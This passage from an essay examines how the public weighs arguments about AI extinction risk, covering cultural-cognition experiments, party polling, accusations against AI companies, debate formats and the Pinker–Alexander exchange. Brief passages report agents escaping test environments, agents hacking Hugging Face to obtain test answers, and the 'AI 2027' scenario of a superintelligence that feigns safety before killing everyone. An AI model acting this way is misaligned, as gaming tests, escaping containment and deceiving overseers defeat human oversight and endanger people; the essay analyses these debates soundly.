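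Which list to use depends on how failures combine, and multiplication can't settle that. An airliner crashes only when several safeguards fail on the same flight, so it makes sense to multiply the chances of failure. A parachutist with one parachute needs every part to work, so it makes sense to multiply the chances of success. LeCun describes AI as more like the airliner, with engineers correcting faults as they appear. Yampolskiy describes it as more like the parachute, since he thinks a single failure could be irreversible. A sceptic who objects to long arguments in general still has to explain why AI is like the airliner.

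### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had a different complaint about long speculative arguments. *If and Then*, his 2007 article about the ethics of nanotechnology, objects to arguments that begin with a mere possibility ("if this technology ever lets people do such-and-such") and go on to consequences that seem to need attention now. By the end, readers have stopped asking whether the possibility is likely, and an imagined future has drawn their attention away from the present. Nordmann thought this was confused, and also wasteful, because people have a limited amount of moral concern and should already be directing it at real technologies. AI ethicists who call superintelligence a distraction make a similar argument.

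People can confuse the chance of a catastrophe if someone builds a superintelligence with the overall chance of a catastrophe. Someone who sees a 20% chance that anyone builds one, and a 50% chance of a catastrophe if they do, should put the risk of a catastrophe from superintelligence at 10%. A reader who has just finished a long book about what a superintelligence would do may well remember only the 50%.

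The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann and other critics in 2008 in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values*. She argued that limiting ethics to likely developments wouldn't focus moral concern on what matters most, since plenty of likely developments are trivial. The stakes also matter, so an unlikely event can deserve attention if it would destroy something very valuable. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason.

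Roache's answer rebuts the claim that nobody should think about remote dangers, but it doesn't show how much to spend on them. It can also be stretched to cover any danger, because an imaginary disaster, however improbable, will outweigh any real problem if it is big enough. So we still need to answer Nordmann's question about how likely the "if" is. The two views are also more compatible than they seem, since nobody can judge how likely a scenario is, or dismiss it, without first speculating about it a little.

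The "if" is less disputed for AI than it was for nanotechnology in 2007. Agents that escape their test environments, for example, were once hypothetical and now exist. Most of the sceptics in the eight-week project expect powerful AI this century themselves, so they can't accuse their opponents of assuming it without argument. They doubt the "then", meaning the consequences their opponents predict.

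## Camps, trust and suspected motives

Few voters will ever estimate the chance of each step toward a catastrophe, so they have to decide whom to believe, and their values affect that decision. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, describe one such effect, cultural cognition, in which people tend to form beliefs about an activity's risks and benefits that fit their opinion of the activity. For example, someone who admires business may find it hard to believe that a profitable product is dangerous, because the danger would justify restricting its maker, while someone who blames business for inequality may believe it easily.

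### Nanotechnology and balanced information

Testing this requires a subject on which people haven't yet taken sides. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues chose nanotechnology, engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. In their December 2006 survey of Americans, 81% had heard little or nothing about it, but 89% had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

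Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, measured the outlook of 1,862 people on two scales. One ran from hierarchy (respect for authority and fixed social roles) to egalitarianism, and the other from individualism to communitarianism. About 1,500 people read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as new medical treatments and food containers that kill bacteria, and one on its possible risks, such as harmful particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated nanotechnology's benefits against its risks on a four-point scale, where a higher score was more favorable to nanotechnology.

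| Group | Average with definition only | Average with balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

The overall average barely differed because scores were higher with the information in some groups and lower in others. Among people who knew only the definition, egalitarian communitarians liked nanotechnology slightly more than hierarchical individualists did, but among people who had read both paragraphs, hierarchical individualists liked it more.

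Kahan and colleagues also challenged the expectation that knowledge would make the public more enthusiastic about nanotechnology. Of the people already familiar with it, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain. It is more likely that people who worry little about technology also tend to read about it.

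The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls the evidence for cultural cognition "strong", which seems generous. Each of the two opposed groups differed by only 0.16 points between conditions. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction, so a small difference in that direction is more likely to count as statistically significant.

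In the summer of 2007 they tried again with about 800 people, half of whom read both an argument for suspending nanotechnology and one for continuing it. Individualists and communitarians moved apart again, by 0.22 points on a six-point scale. Hierarchs and egalitarians moved apart by only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance, and the gap between liberals and conservatives didn't widen.

The pattern also doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because people may have started from different beliefs about whether companies fix hazards. The experiment can't show whether their values biased them or were merely correlated with those beliefs.

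### Does skill at reasoning make it worse?

Kahan later made a bolder claim, known as motivated numeracy. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, his original experiment found that people, mainly those who were good with numbers, misread data that conflicted with their beliefs. If so, the people best equipped to settle the argument about AI might also be the most likely to misread evidence against their own views.

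Later studies have cast doubt on this claim. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested it on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample. People read a table of data more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for their prior beliefs. But numerate people read it more accurately than others whether or not they liked the result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four other studies that didn't find Kahan's effect, and *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no politically motivated reasoning among 1,114 people who judged data on subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

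Kahan's group disputed whether one early failed replication was convincing. That objection is harder to make against the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, who designed it with such complaints in mind. People probably are less critical of evidence they like, but there is little reason to think that being clever makes this worse.

### Is AI becoming a party issue?

For several years, Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did, although cultural cognition seems to predict the opposite, since American conservatives tend to be more hierarchical and individualist than liberals. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50%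 of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

Republicans include both individualists, who like technology companies, and traditionalists, who fear what AI will do to families and religion. A defender of the theory could use this mix to explain Republicans being more worried, equally worried or less worried, so the theory doesn't predict much.

As late as February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) concluded that AI had not yet become a partisan issue. Other polls from that year do show a division:

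- In a poll taken from February 27 to March 3, reported by The Greek Courier (2026), Republicans split evenly on AI, with 33% positive and 33% negative. Among Democrats, 20% were positive and 56% negative.
- Fox News, polling voters ahead of the midterm elections, found that 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.
- The Axios Harris poll found that the parties had viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024 but had moved apart by 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Over the previous year, 44% of Republicans had come to see AI more positively, compared with 35% of Democrats.

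Some of the apparent change may come from the questions the polls asked. Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited, and someone can have a favourable view of AI and still be concerned about it. But the Axios Harris poll compared the same companies over two years, so at least some of the change is probably real.

The most obvious explanation is that Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and backed the AI industry. Republicans may have warmed to AI because their president likes it, and Democrats may have cooled for the same reason. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* supports this, finding that in February 2026 Democrats were less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Democrats may still want strict rules but doubt that this administration will write them.

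The parties are still fairly close on specific questions. The consultancy Penta Group, which collected results from several pollsters, puts the gap between them at 12 points on requiring a safety review before companies release new models and 14 points on worry about losing one's own job. Engagious also found that conservatives and liberals supported the same six safety policies.

This could change quickly if politicians attach AI safety to one side. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They argue that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan but that certain triggers can make a new issue partisan. The Defense Department may have set off such a trigger in September 2026, when it posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which Texas Public Radio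 quotes. Republicans who had never heard of effective altruism could tell from the post which side to take, even though it gave them no information about whether AI is dangerous.

### Marketers, cultists and investors

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, he expected people to question his motives. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him, added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

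Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown a few days after Coxon spoke up. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* still took the timing as a sign that the two men might be acting together. Amodei's essay asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible, and it didn't mention Coxon. The timing is weak evidence of a plan, because an employee and his chief executive who had both watched that summer's events might well speak up in the same week.

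In October 2025, David Sacks began making a more specific accusation, that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. In August 2026 he compared a proposed testing body to the DMV, the American driver-licensing office known for its queues, and predicted that the delays would let China win. By December 1, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) had praised his foresight.

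The same article shows that Sacks and Amodei disagree less about the danger than the accusation suggests. Sacks said that widespread job loss and superintelligence beyond human control are "legitimate things to worry about", but objected that the companies had hyped them far beyond the evidence. He also fears a loss of control that Anthropic itself could cause by training a superintelligence to regard itself as free to reject human instructions, which he called a "recipe for Frankenstein".

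Others have compared Anthropic to a cult. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) contrasts the company's "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse with its trillion-dollar stock market flotation. Critics often combine the cult charge with the charge that the warnings are marketing, but the two contradict each other when aimed at the same person, because a cynical marketer doesn't believe the warning and a cult member believes it too much.

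People who reassure the public are also suspected of self-interest. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in technology companies, founded a political fund with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It backs candidates who favour AI and opposes those who want it regulated. Jensen Huang, who argues against a slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Someone worried about AI can easily dismiss all four as protecting their money. It is harder to dismiss Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton academic, in this way, just as it is harder to dismiss Yoshua Bengio's warnings as marketing.

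Fortune (2026) offered an explanation that doesn't involve motives. It suggested that the surge of alarm in September might be an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which repeating a belief makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. This may well be what happened, but true beliefs can spread this way too, so it wouldn't show that the alarm was misplaced.

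### What a motive can and cannot show

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) calls three versions of the charge against AI companies "clearly false": that talk of extinction makes their products sound powerful, that it distracts from present harms, and that it prepares the way for regulatory capture. Alexander first argues that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, over half of the researchers, mostly academics, gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

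Alexander's second argument is that company heads were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could cooperate on safety. Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be remarkably stupid, and Big Technology agrees. Politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, just as the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations.

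The first two arguments are good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear and that Amodei believes what he says. They are weaker against the charge of regulatory capture, because a sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his company. Amodei's early worry also doesn't show that he is right. People who expected AI to become extremely powerful were more likely both to fear it and to start a company to build it, so a mistake about its power could explain both.

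Bayes' rule shows how a suspected motive can weaken testimony. Suppose Maureen and Pavel, who still put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 0.2%, hear the head of an AI company warn of one. They think there is a 60% chance he would give this warning if a catastrophe were coming and a 20% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so Maureen should rise to about 43% and Pavel to about 0.6%. Then they learn that warnings are good for his business, and decide there was a 60% chance he would have given this one either way. The ratio is now 1, so they should return to 20% and 0.2%.

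They shouldn't go any lower. A motive can make testimony worthless, but worthless testimony isn't evidence for the opposite. Pavel would have reason to drop below 0.2% only if he thought the man was more likely to give the warning when it was false. The same applies to an investor who says that AI is safe. If he would say so whether or not it was true, his claim shouldn't make Maureen more or less worried.

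A warning is more credible when the speaker gives up or risks something to make it. Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Few people would do that for a warning they didn't believe. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can also gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it says this doesn't invalidate their claims. Sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that a warning is correct, since plenty of people have given up more for beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

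How much a speaker's camp or motives matter depends on whether listeners can check the claim. Anyone can examine the steps of Stuart Russell's argument about the coffee-fetching robot, so it is equally good whoever repeats it. But outsiders have to take a company's word for what its unreleased model did in a private test. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators should therefore appeal to the people who distrust him most.

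The charge of regulatory capture also includes a claim that could be true even if everyone who proposed the rules meant well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow down the leading companies, and that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it. He is right about the second point, so settling the matter means reading the bill to see which firms it covers and what it costs them. Pavel, who opposes Maureen's licences because he thinks they would protect the biggest firms, can make his whole case without accusing anyone.

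### Present harms and future catastrophe

The charge of distraction has a longer history and mostly comes from people who want AI companies regulated. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. In the paper, she, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major called such a model a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings words together by probability without understanding them.

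When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in March 2023, its open letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI could be dangerous. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied within days that the letter focused on imaginary, powerful future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought talk of superintelligence made the technology sound more capable than it was. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated content, but wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results.

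Part of the argument is that people who think of AI as a powerful mind that might escape may stop asking who built it and who profits from it. Jerry Kaplan made a similar point about the Hugging Face hack when he blamed a negligent company rather than a runaway machine. Researchers concerned about AI risk can accept this point about responsibility, since most of them also blame the companies.

The other part is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from other worries about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments (meaning that they had recorded their plans in advance), published in 2025. They showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Some headlines described it as a catastrophic risk, others described its present harms, and others its benefits. People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but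 stayed just as concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they saw, people worried more about present harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction claim, that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about other harms. But Gebru and her co-authors were at least as concerned about what regulators do, and legislators have limited time. A committee that spends months on superintelligence may never get to biased hiring software. Research funding and newspaper space are also limited. Survey experiments can't measure whether extinction displaces other issues in these settings. That would take a study of what legislatures and newspapers dropped when they took up extinction. Such a study might instead find that hearings on extinction made it easier to pass rules on everyday harms.

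### Changing the messenger

If people judge a message by who delivers it, they might respond differently when someone else delivers it. Kahan and colleagues tested this in the second half of their 2007 study. Another 800 Americans read the same two arguments about nanotechnology, now each presented with a photograph of a fictional university expert and a list of the expert's books. The titles made the expert's values obvious. One expert had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, while another had written against sexism. The researchers assigned the arguments to the experts at random.

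When an egalitarian expert argued for suspending nanotechnology and a hierarchical one defended it, people divided along cultural lines even more than they had without experts. When the experts swapped arguments, egalitarians became the ones who favoured nanotechnology. When experts of all outlooks appeared on both sides, the cultural division disappeared. Kahan and colleagues recommend aiming for this last arrangement, which they call advocacy pluralism, because people who can't tell which side shares their outlook have to pay attention to the arguments.

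The swap is the most striking result, but also the most likely to depend on the subject. Almost nobody in the study knew anything about nanotechnology, so participants had little besides the expert's values to judge by. People who have followed the AI debate for a year already know what Steve Bannon and Marc Andreessen think. Engagious found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei worked better on liberals than on conservatives, but it didn't test the same words from other speakers. An obvious test would be to have Bannon and Bernie Sanders deliver the same warning, and a conservative and a progressive sceptic deliver the same opposing argument.

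Scientists as a group are another possible messenger. Climate campaigners often tell people what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Kahan's group doubted that this would help. Its experiment on scientific consensus, summarised by the Cultural Cognition Project, found that people with different outlooks form different impressions of what most scientists believe. A liberal and a conservative can therefore both respect science and each think most scientists agree with them.

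van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, reply that consensus messages do work, and support this with a large replication. In their account, people who learn how many scientists agree first correct their estimate of the agreement, then change their own beliefs, and finally become more willing to support action. The first step is a "gateway" to the others. The two sides still disagree about how well this works outside the laboratory, but both want more field studies, as Kahan and Carpenter, in *Reply to ‘Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma’*, acknowledge.

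Consensus messages can also affect opinions of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which such messages increased support for AI that benefits society. A campaigner would struggle to do the same for extinction risk, because scientists don't agree about it. Either side could find a true sentence in the 2024 survey of AI researchers that sounds like a consensus, but an honest message would have to use a question on which researchers mostly agree. According to Alexander, 72% of researchers in the same survey thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority.

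## Public debates and open letters

In Kahan's experiments, people read two opposed arguments about nanotechnology and then gave their opinions in a survey. Outside experiments, the public usually hears or reads both sides of an argument in a live debate, a podcast or an exchange of open letters. Participants behave differently in each format because each rewards different things.

### What a format rewards

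Suppose 500 people vote on the motion "AI threatens human survival" before and after a debate. Each listener has to turn a probability into a yes or no, and listeners will do this differently. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might vote yes because 2% is frighteningly high, or no because extinction probably won't happen. Someone else might go from 20% to 5% during the debate and still vote the same way both times.

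Limited time favours claims that are quicker to make than to answer. Pavel can say in five seconds that people can always switch a computer off, and Maureen would need a couple of minutes to explain why a system with almost any goal would have a reason to stop them. Maureen can say just as quickly that AI researchers see a 16% chance of catastrophe. Pavel would then need a couple of minutes to explain what the survey asked and why the median answer was only 5%.

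Deciding a debate by vote discourages speakers from admitting mistakes. A speaker who realises halfway through that one of his arguments is wrong will lose votes by saying so, so he'll probably move on to another argument. In an open letter, he could think for a week, check what he wrote five years ago, and drop the weak argument while defending the others. But a letter writer can also ignore an opponent's best point, with nobody there to interrupt.

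In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) analysed transcripts of debates that ended in an audience vote. Winners tended to take up their opponents' points during the discussion, while losers kept more to their own. Audiences may therefore reward some engagement with the other side, although a speaker can also take up a point to mock it.

A podcast debate needs neither a vote nor a time limit. In November 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira, who is concerned about AI, debated Craig Kaplan, the owner of superintelligence.com, for about 80 minutes. Kaplan puts his p(doom) at 10% and thinks that networks of AI systems checking each other's work could cut it below 0.01%. In his notes on the episode, *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira writes that they "didn't reach much consensus" and that Kaplan called it one of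 his best podcast appearances because of the pushback. Shapira still invites listeners to decide which of them they agree with.

### The Munk Debate of 2023

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held the best-known formal debate on AI risk in Toronto on June 22, 2023, three months after the open letter calling for a pause. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who worked on the "stochastic parrots" paper). LeCun expected engineers to build controllable systems step by step, while Mitchell thought the fear of extinction was speculative and drew attention away from present harms.

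Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. Afterwards, 64% voted for it and 36% against. The Munk Debates count the side that gains votes as the winner, so LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, won even though most of the audience still voted for it.

A shift of three points doesn't show that the motion's opponents argued better. Suppose both pairs were equally persuasive, and each converted 9% of the people who had started on the other side. The motion would lose about six of its 67 points and gain about three of the other side's 33. It would end up at 64%, as it did. The side that starts with fewer supporters has more people to convert, so this scoring system favors it even when both sides are equally persuasive.

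The result could also have come about without anyone changing their mind. If 1,000 people voted the first time, 670 of them for the motion, and 83 of those 670 left before the second vote, the motion would have had 587 of the remaining 917 votes, which is also 64%. Or many more people could have changed their minds than the three-point difference suggests, since 20% of the audience might have switched one way and 17% the other. To find out, an organiser has to link each person's first vote to their second.

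Even a large shift would have been hard to interpret, because the motion specified no probability or deadline. Bengio thinks the danger is serious and LeCun doesn't, but a listener could agree with LeCun that engineers will probably cope and still think AI "poses a threat" because it might go catastrophically wrong.

### An evening at Harvard

The organisers of a public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026 collected better data, but the event was less balanced. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds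 of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for about the last 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed an optional, anonymous survey on their phones both before and after it. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the ranges in that part of the scale are 20 points wide, any change in the median there is recorded as at least 20 points.

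Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one. Most of those who changed their answer had heard less about the subject.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
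| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(The one remaining person had heard nothing about it before, and moved up.)

60% of those with a little prior familiarity became more worried, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The groups had started with similar estimates, but the less familiar people ended up more worried. One would expect this if the arguments are good, because newcomers were hearing them for the first time and experts had already taken them into account. One would also expect it if the arguments are weak but sound convincing to people who don't know the replies. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gained more from Kestin's objections, but only two experts changed their views at all.

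Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for everyone. Kestin and Soares take the rise as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That seems too generous, since an hour with one persuasive speaker would tend to make people surer whether or not he was right.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt they ought to give a higher number. The study had no comparison group. Soares had been trying to persuade the audience, and he co-wrote the study with the man who had interviewed him.

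The event shows that a yes-or-no vote can hide many changes of opinion. If the organisers had asked only whether the risk was at least 40%, the share answering yes would have risen from 57% to 65%, a net change of about seven people, even though 35 people had changed their answer. The Toronto and Harvard audiences moved in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the Toronto audience heard two speakers from each side, while the Harvard audience heard one speaker and a moderator. A more informative experiment would give a sceptic the same amount of time with a similar audience and ask both audiences again a month later.

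### Letters with many signatures

The Harvard survey also measured agreement with the one-sentence statement of May 2023, in which AI researchers and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement was 93% before the event and 96% afterwards. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, and among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did.

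The signatures don't show how likely any signatory thinks extinction is. The statement contains no probability, deadline or policy, so a person who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 90% can both sign. This is also why it attracted so many well-known signatories. Organisers of open letters want signatures, so they have a reason to leave out anything that might deter potential signatories. The pause letter of March 2023 was more specific, naming both an action and a length of time, and some of the researchers it cited for support publicly rejected it.

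The open letter of July 2026, signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, is a more careful example. The signers warned of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they didn't mention extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

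The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires the wording for this reason. People could sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene, and they didn't have to endorse any particular view of the risks, so Maureen and Pavel could probably both have signed. But he also takes the letter as proof that many employees are "terrified of what might happen next", which it can't be if people who aren't terrified could sign it comfortably. The signatures do show that 1,224 people with inside knowledge think a loss of control is a real possibility and want governments to be able to respond.

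### Pinker and Alexander exchange letters

Two people writing open letters to each other can be specific because they don't need to collect signatures. The longest recent exchange of this kind is between Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of AI risk, and Scott Alexander, who is concerned about it.

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander took part in email discussions about whether language models would keep getting better as developers made them larger. According to Aaronson, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Pinker was among those more impressed by the blunders of OpenAI's GPT-3, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker complained that people who worry about existential risk from AI build long chains of reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after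 another". The blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the remark in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), and the blog's writer called it harsh but close to his own view.

On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous", and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". The audience would vote, with money bet on the result. Shapira lists the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000. Many podcasters and debating societies immediately offered to host the debate.

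Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He says they reduce a complex issue to two options, reward zingers, turn into contests for dominance, and depend on who comes to watch. He had taken part in only one, also a Munk Debate, in which he and Matt Ridley beat Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened it by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker apologised to Alexander for any unintended offence, said he admired him immensely, and set out four arguments against scenarios in which AI destroys humanity.

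Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing about AI had been dishonourable, and wanted to read it back to him on stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

Pinker's answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out on November 23 and takes almost an hour to read. Its first part is headed "Really? Really?" Four days later, Michael Shermer interviewed him for the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). They discussed whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where estimates of the odds of extinction come from.

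### What the two men disagree about

Pinker's first argument was that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, and on to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. It is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment. He had made similar points in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* to Richard Hanania, who wondered whether arguments about IQ had primed people to imagine a single scale for every species and machine.

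Alexander replied that his case needs only the fact that each generation of models is better than the last, and the expectation that this will continue until models are better than people. In 2022 Marcus had pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't count three trophies on a table, and Pinker had doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 could count them easily, and by the time Alexander wrote his reply, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on very different tests. He rejected the argument that nothing can be smarter than a human because there are many kinds of intelligence. He compared it to arguing that no machine can be bigger than a human because some things are tall and others are wide, even though a cruise ship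 is bigger than a person by any definition.

Alexander clearly has the stronger argument about the definition. If both men stopped using the word "intelligence", he could still say that models keep improving at nearly everything people test them on, and Pinker's objection wouldn't apply. The record of the last few years also supports him. But he can't use test scores to answer the other half of Pinker's argument, about observation and experiment. A model can prove a theorem using only a computer, whereas a drug trial takes months however clever its designer is. The two men could agree on every definition and still make different predictions about how much such delays would slow down a superintelligence.

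Their second difference is over where an AI's goals come from, which is a question about causes. In the best-known doomsday example, an AI that somebody has told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports Pinker's view that such stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assume that a system would pursue one goal like a maniac. Alexander's position, as Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, summarises it, is that a machine can end up with goals its builders didn't intend. (Robbins writes as the novelist Ayn Rand, awarding points to each man, so her summaries are short and not always kind.)

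These two claims are compatible. The imaginary paperclip machine would seize power only to make more paperclips, not out of a desire to dominate anyone, so Pinker's first objection does not apply to it. His second is stronger, because developers train real models to weigh many considerations at once. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face for the answers to a test were single-minded. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls the incident a clear example of the paperclip problem with much lower stakes. Pinker could reply, as Jerry Kaplan did, that OpenAI had switched the safety controls off. The two men would then be arguing about whether careful engineering can prevent unintended goals, which is a more useful question than whether machines are power-hungry.

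They also make different forecasts about people. According to Robbins, Pinker thinks humanity has some protection because AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander expects people to give up control of that supply. In "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and Pinker quotes, a superintelligence at first appears safe, cures most diseases and ends poverty. It kills everyone only after it has covered the prairies with its own factories. Pinker's point is true of AI today, and Alexander can accept it. They disagree about what people would do once AI had made them rich, and neither can yet prove the other wrong.

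Alexander's numbers have also drawn criticism. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling them "moods with decimal points", and says that Alexander defended making such calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to putting guesses into figures. Alexander's published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three. Such changes could reflect new evidence or a change of mood, and readers can't tell which from the figures alone.

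Pinker says that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but then points out that 2027, which "AI 2027" gives as the most likely year, is only about six weeks away. A reader could easily conclude that "AI 2027" predicted extinction in 2027. In the passage Pinker quotes, extinction happens in mid-2030, so the year in the title must refer to an earlier stage of the story.

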